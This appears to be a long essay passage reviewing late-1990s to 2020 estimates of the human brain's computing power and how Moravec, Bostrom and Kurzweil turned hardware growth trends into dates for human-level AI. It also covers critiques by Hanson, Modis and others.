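Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four numbers. He took 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal:

10<sup>11</sup> × (5 × 10<sup>3</sup>) × 10<sup>2</sup> × 5 = 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>

He rounded this down to 10<sup>17</sup> ops. The last step treats one bit as one operation, which is a convention rather than a finding about brains.

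Bostrom thought the true number could not be much higher than this but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the brain's noise, so many signals may be redundant. He regarded Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> as a reasonable lower figure. He also argued that the retina was unlikely to be more wasteful than the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which does most of its higher-level thinking. The retina finds edges, a basic task that evolution has had a long time to optimize. If the cortex is less efficient, a computer could replace a given amount of it with less computing power than the same amount of retina would require, and Moravec's method would overstate what is needed.

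Kurzweil made a similar count in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron, or 10<sup>14</sup> in all, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> per second. Carlsmith reports that in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept the 10<sup>14</sup> connections and assumed that each could act once every five milliseconds. This is the same rate, but Kurzweil rounded the total to 10<sup>16</sup>. For a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, which raised the total to 10<sup>19</sup>.

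Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and transhumanist, proposed another estimate in a March 1998 comment on Moravec's article. He began with the cortex's columns, groups of about 100 neurons that he treated as single units. There are around 10<sup>8</sup> columns, and he assumed that each connects to about 1 percent of the others, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> links. If each link carries 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, a computer would need to run 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

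| Estimate | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina at 10<sup>9</sup>, multiplied by 10<sup>5</sup> for the brain's volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>14</sup> connections, each acting every 5 milliseconds | about 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> links between columns, 100 signals per second | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10<sup>14</sup> connections, 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
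| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, 100 signals per second, 5 bits each | about 10<sup>17</sup> |

The four counts of signals all use the same method, so they don't independently support a figure between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith lists many more counts of this kind and observes that they differ mainly in how many synapses and how much firing they assume. If the method is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong.

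They also use firing rates that are probably too high. Firing uses energy, and the brain doesn't have enough for 100 signals per second at every synapse. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of only 1.8 signals per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body consumes. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 per second. At one signal per second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> and Kurzweil's 1999 figure falls to 10<sup>14</sup>, the same as Moravec's. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the assumed firing rates.

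### Is the retina a fair sample of the brain?

Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is highly optimized, has a very regular structure, and must be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might do much more computing in the same space. Because the tissues differ, he also thought Moravec should have compared them by number of neurons instead of volume. With 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> neurons, the brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina by neuron count, instead of 100,000 times by volume.

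By Sandberg's numbers, Moravec's estimate is ten to a hundred times too large, though Sandberg concluded that it might be too small by that factor. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, a range that includes Deep Blue's 3 million. If the number of neurons were the right measure, Deep Blue might already have had as much raw power as a human brain in 1997.

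Moravec did not comment on the slip. He defended volume on evolutionary grounds, arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one twice as large. Evolution should therefore maximize the computing done in each cubic centimeter, however many cells that takes, and one neuron with ten thousand synapses might compute as much as fifty small ones. He agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. The retina might be unusually efficient, because vision matters so much and the tissue has to be thin enough to let light through. His figure for the brain would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have produced better designs there, which would make his figure too low. He could not tell which effect was larger.

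He rejected Sandberg's count of signals altogether, replying that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". This is a good reason to prefer his method where researchers know what the final computation is. They know it reasonably well for the retina but not for most of the brain.

Another commenter, Paul Hughes, thought Moravec had left out the machinery inside each neuron. Neurons contain microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, and some researchers believed that these also process information. Hughes wrote that if they do, Moravec's figures would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison started with what the whole retina does rather than with neurons, so it already included the contribution of every mechanism inside the retina, known or unknown. Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a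 Polish university, added that he saw no evidence of microtubules computing anything. He noted that all complex cells have them, including those of creatures without brains.

Moravec's reply works for the retina, provided that the retina does nothing important besides finding edges and motion. Neurons elsewhere may do more computing with their internal machinery. Carlsmith reports that Kurzweil scaled up from a model of how the brain locates sounds and got 10<sup>14</sup>, and from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and got 10<sup>15</sup>. Both are close to Moravec's result, which supports it a little. But all three regions deal with perception or movement, where scientists have some idea of what the circuits are for. No such estimate existed for the parts of the brain that plan or reason.

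### The 1992 workshop and the effect on dates

Specialists disagreed even more widely than the forecasters did. Citing a personal communication, Vinge described three camps at a 1992 workshop organized by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. A minority believed that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers thought, which might leave the computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. One of the papers this group relied on modeled computation in the skeletons of neurons, an idea that Hughes raised against Moravec six years later.

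Errors this large have a limited effect on a forecast. If computing power doubles every *d* years and the brain needs *F* times more of it than a forecaster assumed, the predicted date moves later by *d* × log<sub>2</sub> *F* years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, which delays the date by 10 years if power doubles every twelve months and 15 if it doubles every eighteen. Sandberg's hundredfold disagreement with Moravec shifts the date by only 7 to 10 years. The gap between the two minorities at the workshop, a factor of ten million, is about 23 doublings, or 23 to 35 years.

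Because computing power was growing so fast, forecasters did not need a precise figure for the brain's power. Bostrom used both 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>, and the dates he derived from them are only 11 to 16 years apart. If growth slowed to one doubling every four years, though, a thousandfold error would shift the date by forty years. Vinge's window was only twenty-five years wide, so a difference of 23 to 35 years was enough to determine whether he was right.

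### Later reviews

Bostrom returned to the question in a 2005 postscript, after a Swiss institute and IBM had begun the Blue Brain project. Its researchers planned to simulate one column of the cortex, with 10,000 realistic neurons, on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, a hundred times more than his earlier upper figure. The new figure implies a brain with only about a million columns, or 10 billion neurons. With the 100 billion neurons he had assumed in 1998, it would be ten times higher. He thought that a successful simulation would put a firm upper limit on the computing power that human intelligence requires.

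In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. As Carlsmith summarizes it, the estimates start at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a model that represents neurons in groups. They rise to 10<sup>18</sup> for a network of individually firing neurons, 10<sup>25</sup> for a simulation of the brain's chemical metabolism, and 10<sup>43</sup> for a simulation that reproduces the random behavior of single molecules. The highest estimate is 28 powers of ten above the lowest, or about 93 doublings, which would take some 140 years at eighteen months each.

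An informal poll at a workshop on emulation suggested that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between individually firing neurons and metabolism, though Carlsmith warns that the attendees were far from a random sample. The roadmap's question was also harder than Moravec's, because an emulation has to copy a brain's workings, whereas Moravec only wanted a machine that could do the same things by any efficient means.

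Carlsmith's own review is the most thorough of these. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than thirty experts. He gave his results in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation. He tried to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can do, which may be well above the minimum. He compared this to planning a brick bridge with only an old bridge to study. You can count its bricks to learn how many would be enough, but a better design might use fewer.

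He gave the most weight to modeling how neurons signal to each other. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and 0.1 to 1 signals per second at each, the brain handles between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. In the simplest model, each signal takes a single addition. A computer must also work out when each neuron fires, and the number of operations this takes depends heavily on the model. One simple model needs 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. An artificial neural network trained to reproduce one very detailed model of a neuron would need about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

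Carlsmith suspected that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was already more detailed than necessary, and he considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s a plausible range. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He relied less on methods like Moravec's because he was unsure what it takes to reproduce everything the retina does and how far the rest of the brain resembles it. Even so, his range includes every estimate in the table above, and Moravec's is only ten times lower than his central figure.

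Physics also sets a limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that it therefore cannot perform more than about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith did not think this argument was conclusive, but he considered it unlikely that a computer would need more than such limits suggest. If he is right, the highest figures in the roadmap describe the computing power needed to simulate brain tissue and have little to do with how much thinking requires.

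Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists had no consensus on any of this, and two of his examples show how little they understood. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Two researchers also applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor. Although they could observe and change every part of it, the methods did not give a meaningful description of how the chip processed information.

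### Speed without a program

These figures estimate how fast a computer must be to run a mind once the program exists. They don't indicate how hard the program is to write. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the human brain. He warned that even if his estimates were right, machines as capable as a brain might not arrive soon, because creating the software could be very hard. Producing it by training also takes far more computing than running it.

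Duch made the same objection to Moravec in 1998. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, but not much had come of it. He thought speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. He pointed out that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. He estimated that computers had until recently been too weak by a factor of a hundred million.

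The mouse example is a good argument that too little computing power can prevent intelligence, but it doesn't show that enough power produces it. Bostrom's example of whales and dolphins suggests that it may not, since they have much larger cortices than humans but no human-level language or abstract understanding. He thought the difference might be simple, perhaps no more than an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. A programmer with a powerful enough computer would still have to discover it.

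The program also affects how much power is necessary. Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> ops would be enough only if programmers knew how to replace groups of a thousand neurons with something that needed much less computation. Bostrom pointed out that researchers might learn how to do this only after building a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case the first human-level machine would need far more computing power than Moravec estimated, and only later machines could use less.

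## How did the forecasters turn the growth of computing into dates?

A forecaster needs three numbers to date human-equivalent hardware. These are the computing power that a mind requires (*R*), the power of a computer that exists now (*A*), and the doubling time in years (*d*). The waiting time in years is then:

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*/*A*)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two machines.

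Bostrom, Moravec and Kurzweil all reasoned roughly this way. They disagreed about how powerful the brain is and about which computer to compare it with. Bostrom asked when the world's best supercomputer would match a brain, and Moravec asked when a $1,000 machine would. The choice of computer changed the predicted date more than their different estimates of the brain's power did.

### Bostrom's supercomputer

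Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ops. He used two doubling times: eighteen months, which was his version of Moore's law, and twelve months, which the latest data suggested. The formula gives these dates for his lower and upper estimates of the brain:

| Brain's power (ops) | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months | Dates Bostrom printed |
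|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |

His printed dates are up to two years later than those the formula gives. Rounding may explain most of the difference, since his unrounded estimate of 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> gives 2015 and 2024. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

These dates apply to the best experimental machines, which AI researchers would not necessarily get to use. The US government had ordered a $94 million computer for nuclear weapons work that would be twice as fast as the 1997 record holder. Bostrom pointed out that at such prices even massive extra funding would gain little in the short term. In the formula, doubling the budget brings the date forward only by the time computing power takes to double. He allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories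 to get machines of this power, or less if funders understood what was at stake.

He estimated the software separately. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years, or by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them. He therefore argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century, a period that ends years after most of his hardware dates.

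### Moravec's thousand-dollar machine

Moravec plotted about 150 calculators and computers built between 1900 and 1997 by the number of MIPS that $1,000 would buy. He used a logarithmic scale, on which a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. His points curved upward instead, and he described the growth as faster than exponential. Power per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, or one doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or one every two years. He put the doubling time at eighteen months in the 1980s and twelve months in the late 1990s.

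Moravec thought that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors ten years later would have more than enough. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He argued that a twenty-million-dollar machine was more valuable for scientific calculations than for imitating one person when millions of inexpensive people were available. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for the "brain".

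The date depends considerably on the price of the computer. A $20 million computer costs 20,000 times as much as a $1,000 one, and 20,000 is about 14 doublings. If supercomputers matched the brain in 2008, a $1,000 machine would do so in 2022 with a doubling every twelve months, or in 2029 with one every eighteen. Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030.

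Moravec's economic argument is reasonable for robot workers, since nobody would pay millions for each one. It is weaker for the first machine to reach human level, because a program can be copied, as he noted in the same article. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, then copy the results into all of them. A company that expected to sell a million copies might well spend $20 million on the first. His $1,000 threshold is therefore better for predicting when thinking machines will become common than when somebody will first build one.

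He also gave separate dates for sufficiently powerful hardware and for machines that could match human abilities. He compared the growth of computing to a flood slowly covering a landscape of human abilities, and thought it would cover the highest peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

People have often misreported Moravec's earlier forecast, partly because it contained several dates. In *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of his 1998 figure. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both dates come from the same trend, applied to computers at different prices. The personal computer is 10,000 times cheaper, so computing power per dollar would have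 to double about 13 more times, which would take about 20 years at eighteen months per doubling.

Moravec's date of about 2010 was for the supercomputer's raw power, though Yudkowsky, in a 2021 critique, treated it as a forecast of strong AI, meaning machines as intelligent as people. Others have quoted the book's phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. Readers disagree about whether this meant intelligent machines or only a personal computer with enough power for human-level intelligence. Moravec also described robots that would work alongside people in half a century, around 2038. They would reason far better than humans but perceive and move only about as well. His forecast for intelligent machines therefore falls between the late 2020s and the late 2030s.

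Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but he still expected personal computers to match it in about 2030. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, the higher estimate would have delayed that date by five years. He had also concluded that computers were improving faster, which offset the delay.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated the growth of computing as one case of a more general law. He argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its pace increases exponentially. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more productive, which increases the rate of growth itself. He called the result "double" exponential growth.

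Like Moravec, Kurzweil plotted computing power per $1,000. He used 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found a curve that bent upward. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. He gave the same figures in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, where he also wrote that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per $1,000 and that the industry was now adding another every day.

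His mathematical model makes two assumptions. The power of new computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and this knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use. With constant spending, these assumptions produce an ordinary exponential. If spending also grows exponentially, they produce a double one. (The solution Kurzweil printed contains a slip, because its exponent grows only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) In year *y*, the fitted curve gives this many calculations per second for $1,000:

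10<sup>6 × 3.4<sup>(*y* − 1900)/100</sup> − 11</sup>

Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 of computing performed about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. Assuming that a brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, he concluded that $1,000 would buy the power of one human brain around 2023 and that of ten billion brains, his round figure for the human race, around 2049. One cent would buy the same amounts around 2037 and 2059. He was not entirely consistent, since he wrote further on that supercomputers would match a brain by 2010 and personal computers around 2020.

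The double exponential matters more for his later dates than for his first one. In his formula, the doubling time is about fourteen months in 2000 and keeps shrinking. If it had stayed there, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2028, only four years later than his formula implies, but the whole human race's worth around 2068 instead of 2049. His dates also assume hardware specialized for the calculations that neural networks use, which he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this assumption made the dates about six years earlier.

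Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for AI and expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning it in detail and copying its design. This is why his date for AI is later than his date for hardware. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he was confident that researchers would build an AI able to pass as human by 2029, and he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it.

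Kurzweil also set a date for the singularity, 2045, in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) about matching the brain's computing power. He predicted that by then people would have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they had created (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). The date is close to 2049, the year when, by his earlier formula, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all humanity.

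Kurzweil's 2045 and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 refer to different events. Vinge meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* notes that Kurzweil defined the singularity more vaguely, as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it". On that view, Vinge's event would follow soon after 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level computers, so the two forecasts are only a few years apart.

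### Which events count?

Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of technological progress as a whole was doubling every decade. Unlike computing speed per dollar, such progress has no natural unit. His evidence included a chart of milestones from the origin of the universe to the Internet, with steadily shorter intervals between them. To answer the objection that anyone can produce such a chart by choosing the right events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, so that the pattern would not depend on his own choices.

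The lists came from two articles by Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) objected that they were much weaker evidence than Kurzweil claimed. Of the original fourteen lists, one consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had reached him without dates, so he had supplied them himself. He had drawn on the other twelve lists for both the guesses and the dates. Another list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Only one list, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period and came with its own dates.

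In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) raised the possibility that there is no acceleration at all. People know more about recent events, and societies remember fewer old ones, which might be enough to produce the whole pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. Removing the weak lists would not correct this bias. It is a more serious problem than the duplicated lists, because even fifteen fully independent authors would share it if they all lived in the same century.

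Modis also showed how little such data constrain a forecast. He fitted two curves to his milestones, an exponential and an S-curve, which rises like an exponential at first and then levels off. The S-curve fitted slightly better, but he considered this weak evidence. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. The S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the three milestones the exponential predicted by then had appeared. That supports him only if one trusts his judgment about what counts as a milestone, and he had found the same problem in Kurzweil's chart.

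Kurzweil derived the hardware dates from the price of computing, so they do not depend on any of this. His choice of machines could still have affected the curve, since he plotted 49 that he described as "famous." The curve from Moravec's much longer list also bends upward, though the two lists may share many machines.

Modis thought Kurzweil saw a double exponential in the price curve only because Kurzweil had divided performance by price. If each follows its own S-curve, as Modis believed, their ratio can look like a double exponential for a while and then grow more slowly than an ordinary exponential. He also rejected the idea that an exponential has a "knee" where growth becomes explosive. An exponential always grows at the same percentage rate, and where the knee seems to be depends on the chart's scale.

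If the curve has no knee, its shape cannot single out a year such as 2045. Like Vinge, Kurzweil did not mean that anything would become infinite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told the writer Kevin Kelly that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult but not impossible to see past. On this view, the date depends on how much change a forecaster thinks people can see past.

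### How long can a trend last?

Modis argued that all natural growth eventually levels off. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. But he regarded integrated circuits as the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had taken over as the previous one reached its limits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He thought computing would not reach its physical limits until after the twenty-first century. Modis replied that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

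Both can be right, because the disagreement is about how far away the ceiling is, and the early part of a curve contains almost no information about that. Modis calculated that when an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent above the S-curve. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is about 1 percent, which is too small to see in data as scattered as the prices of old computers. His work on world population shows how large the error can be. His 2006 review put the ceiling at 9 billion people, based on growth in the twentieth century. In 2012, he also fitted an S-curve to the past two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion, though he warned that this figure was very uncertain.

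Moravec relied on the chip industry's record of overcoming obstacles. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers wide, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress was nearly over. Progress sped up instead, because laboratories already had solutions that the engineers had barely noticed. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, and he thought they would prove wrong for the same reason. He expected existing methods to last another decade, followed by components that exploit the quantum effects that would ruin ordinary transistors. The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that progress will end, but it doesn't show that the next technology will arrive on time or improve at the same rate.

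Bostrom was more cautious than Moravec or Kurzweil. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. Growth might well continue, but forecasters could no longer use the trend as an argument that it would. They would have to look at what was physically possible, which is little help in predicting when anyone will build it. His own dates for 10<sup>14</sup> ops, 2004 and 2008, fall within the period for which he trusted the trend, but his dates for 10<sup>17</sup> ops, 2015 and 2024, do not.

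He later added four postscripts. In 2000, he stressed that forecasters should use the version of Moore's law based on price, because supercomputers were now gaining more from extra processors than from faster ones. In October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L performed 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. That is about one doubling every thirteen months from his 1997 starting point. But he had seen no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

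In March 2008, Bostrom wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately when he outlined "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the century, and that he had not meant to deny that there was also a case against. Taking everything into account, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

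## Was computing power what held AI back?

The date when hardware will match the human brain can be used to predict when AI will arrive only if a lack of computing power is what delays AI. Moravec argued that it was, claiming that AI programs tend to improve as fast as their developers' computers do. He used this to explain why the field had achieved so little by 1990. Computers in general had become a hundred thousand times more powerful since 1960, but he said the ones that ran AI programs had hardly improved.

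### Thirty years at one MIPS

In the 1950s, the few AI centers had some of the largest computers in existence. Their early reasoning and translation programs disappointed funders, and military money became scarce at the end of the Vietnam War. Researchers therefore bought cheaper machines each decade, but computers were improving so fast that each machine was about as powerful as the one before it.

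| Period | Typical computer for AI | Approximate price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | less than 1 |
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | less than 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

After 1990 there was no reason to buy a cheaper computer, and the power available to a single program began to double about once a year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive vans across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

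Moravec also listed what vision programs could do at each level of computing power. With 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. With 10, it could track a gray patch in a complicated scene, as cruise missiles did, and with 100 it could follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings and that 10,000 would let it find objects in clutter. He based the last figure on programs that could already do this in about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine.

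Faster machines changed how people wrote the programs, too. In the late 1980s, character readers running at 10 MIPS relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recognizer Sphinx II, which Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, had about 115 MIPS, most of it in special circuits. After learning from hundreds of hours of recorded speech, it could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker.

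Moravec's best evidence is computer chess, which comes close to a natural experiment. IBM, Cray and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess never went through the freeze. A 1958 program played atrociously, but by 1997 a computer had beaten the world champion. Over those four decades, the number of move sequences that chess computers could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas and large collections of stored openings and endings. But chess differed from the rest of AI in more than computing power. It also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, and its fixed rules and numerical ratings made it easy for them to check whether a change had helped.

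### Hanson's objections

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, wrote that Moravec's article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. But he thought Moravec had taken his examples from the fields where his claim was most likely to hold. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they believed progress there required faster computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the enormous amount of knowledge that people would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers would not help much with those problems.

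Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to achieve intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed most human intuition was unconscious and required trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in acquiring those terabytes would also depend on hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but he acknowledged that larger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. For the time being, he still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

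Hanson also asked whose computer determined the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, AI could advance much faster by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it was the best machine that anyone in the field could use, Moravec had to show that the best machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS, even though some laboratories had owned an exotic parallel computer called the Connection Machine.

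In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a parallel computer with 4,096 processors, but communication between them was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop computer already ran at 20 MIPS. He also estimated that giving all the equipment to 1 percent of AI sites would multiply each one's computing power by a hundred, an advantage of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that even after that cut, each of those sites would have ten times its original computing power, so by Moravec's reasoning progress should still speed up.

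### Ten researchers or a thousand

Moravec then worked out a simple model in which a researcher and a standard workstation each cost $100,000 a year, and the workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Computing power is proportional to price, and its cost halves every year. The standard workstation has to become a million times more powerful, which takes about 20 doublings, and Moravec dated this to year 20. Human-level AI arrives a year earlier for every doubling of the money spent on each researcher's computer.

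| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year of human-level AI | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 workstations | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 workstations | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 workstations | 14 | 140 |

The final column, which multiplies the first by the third, is an addition to Moravec's model. The ten researchers would have to do in 140 years of combined work what the thousand did in 20,000, so each year of their work would have to be about 140 times as productive. Moravec did not think this was possible, because he saw AI research as trial and error that depended on luck. Luck depended on "having enough lottery tickets", and ten people would not make enough attempts.

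The model therefore doesn't test his thesis. It assumes that the necessary discoveries will be ready when the hardware is, then calculates when that will be. Hanson wrote that a complete model would specify how many trials were needed and how the number of successes depended on both researchers and machines, a relationship economists call a production function. Without one, the model allows odd strategies. Hanson noted that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best strategy would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

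David Villa, another commenter, thought a $20 million computer would be worth buying for AI, because a slightly larger investment might produce a machine that could improve itself. Moravec answered that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions and that nobody outside a small circle expected it to pay off. Since a crash project might bring AI only a few years closer, he was happy to keep working patiently toward AI around 2020. He conceded that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft later did this for OpenAI, and AI companies' spending on computers became one of the main reasons their systems had more computing power.

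Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested using specialized chips. He guessed that an engineer could match Deep Blue's 256 chess processors by adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer. If so, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and the rest was "merely" programming. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped, as with graphics chips, but thought the advantage might be fleeting.

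Duch, who had told Moravec that speed and the right structure were both necessary, listed some problems he doubted speed would solve. Programs needed ways to represent complicated knowledge, time and space, as well as common sense and perhaps a body. He thought go was much harder to program than chess, and everyday thinking far harder than go. Neural networks did not impress him either, because researchers could simulate only a few neurons realistically or use many crude imitations that were "not able to do the same job". Moravec replied that the robots around him could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were by then driving across the country with no more computing power than an insect's brain. He expected robots to move and perceive as well as lizards by 2010.

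### Bostrom's route to the software

Bostrom accepted Moravec's explanation of the freeze. He argued that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s with computers that ran at about 10<sup>6</sup> ops, and that this obstacle was about to disappear. His argument counters the claim that the early failures proved AI impossible, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only cause, because the field may also have lacked the necessary ideas.

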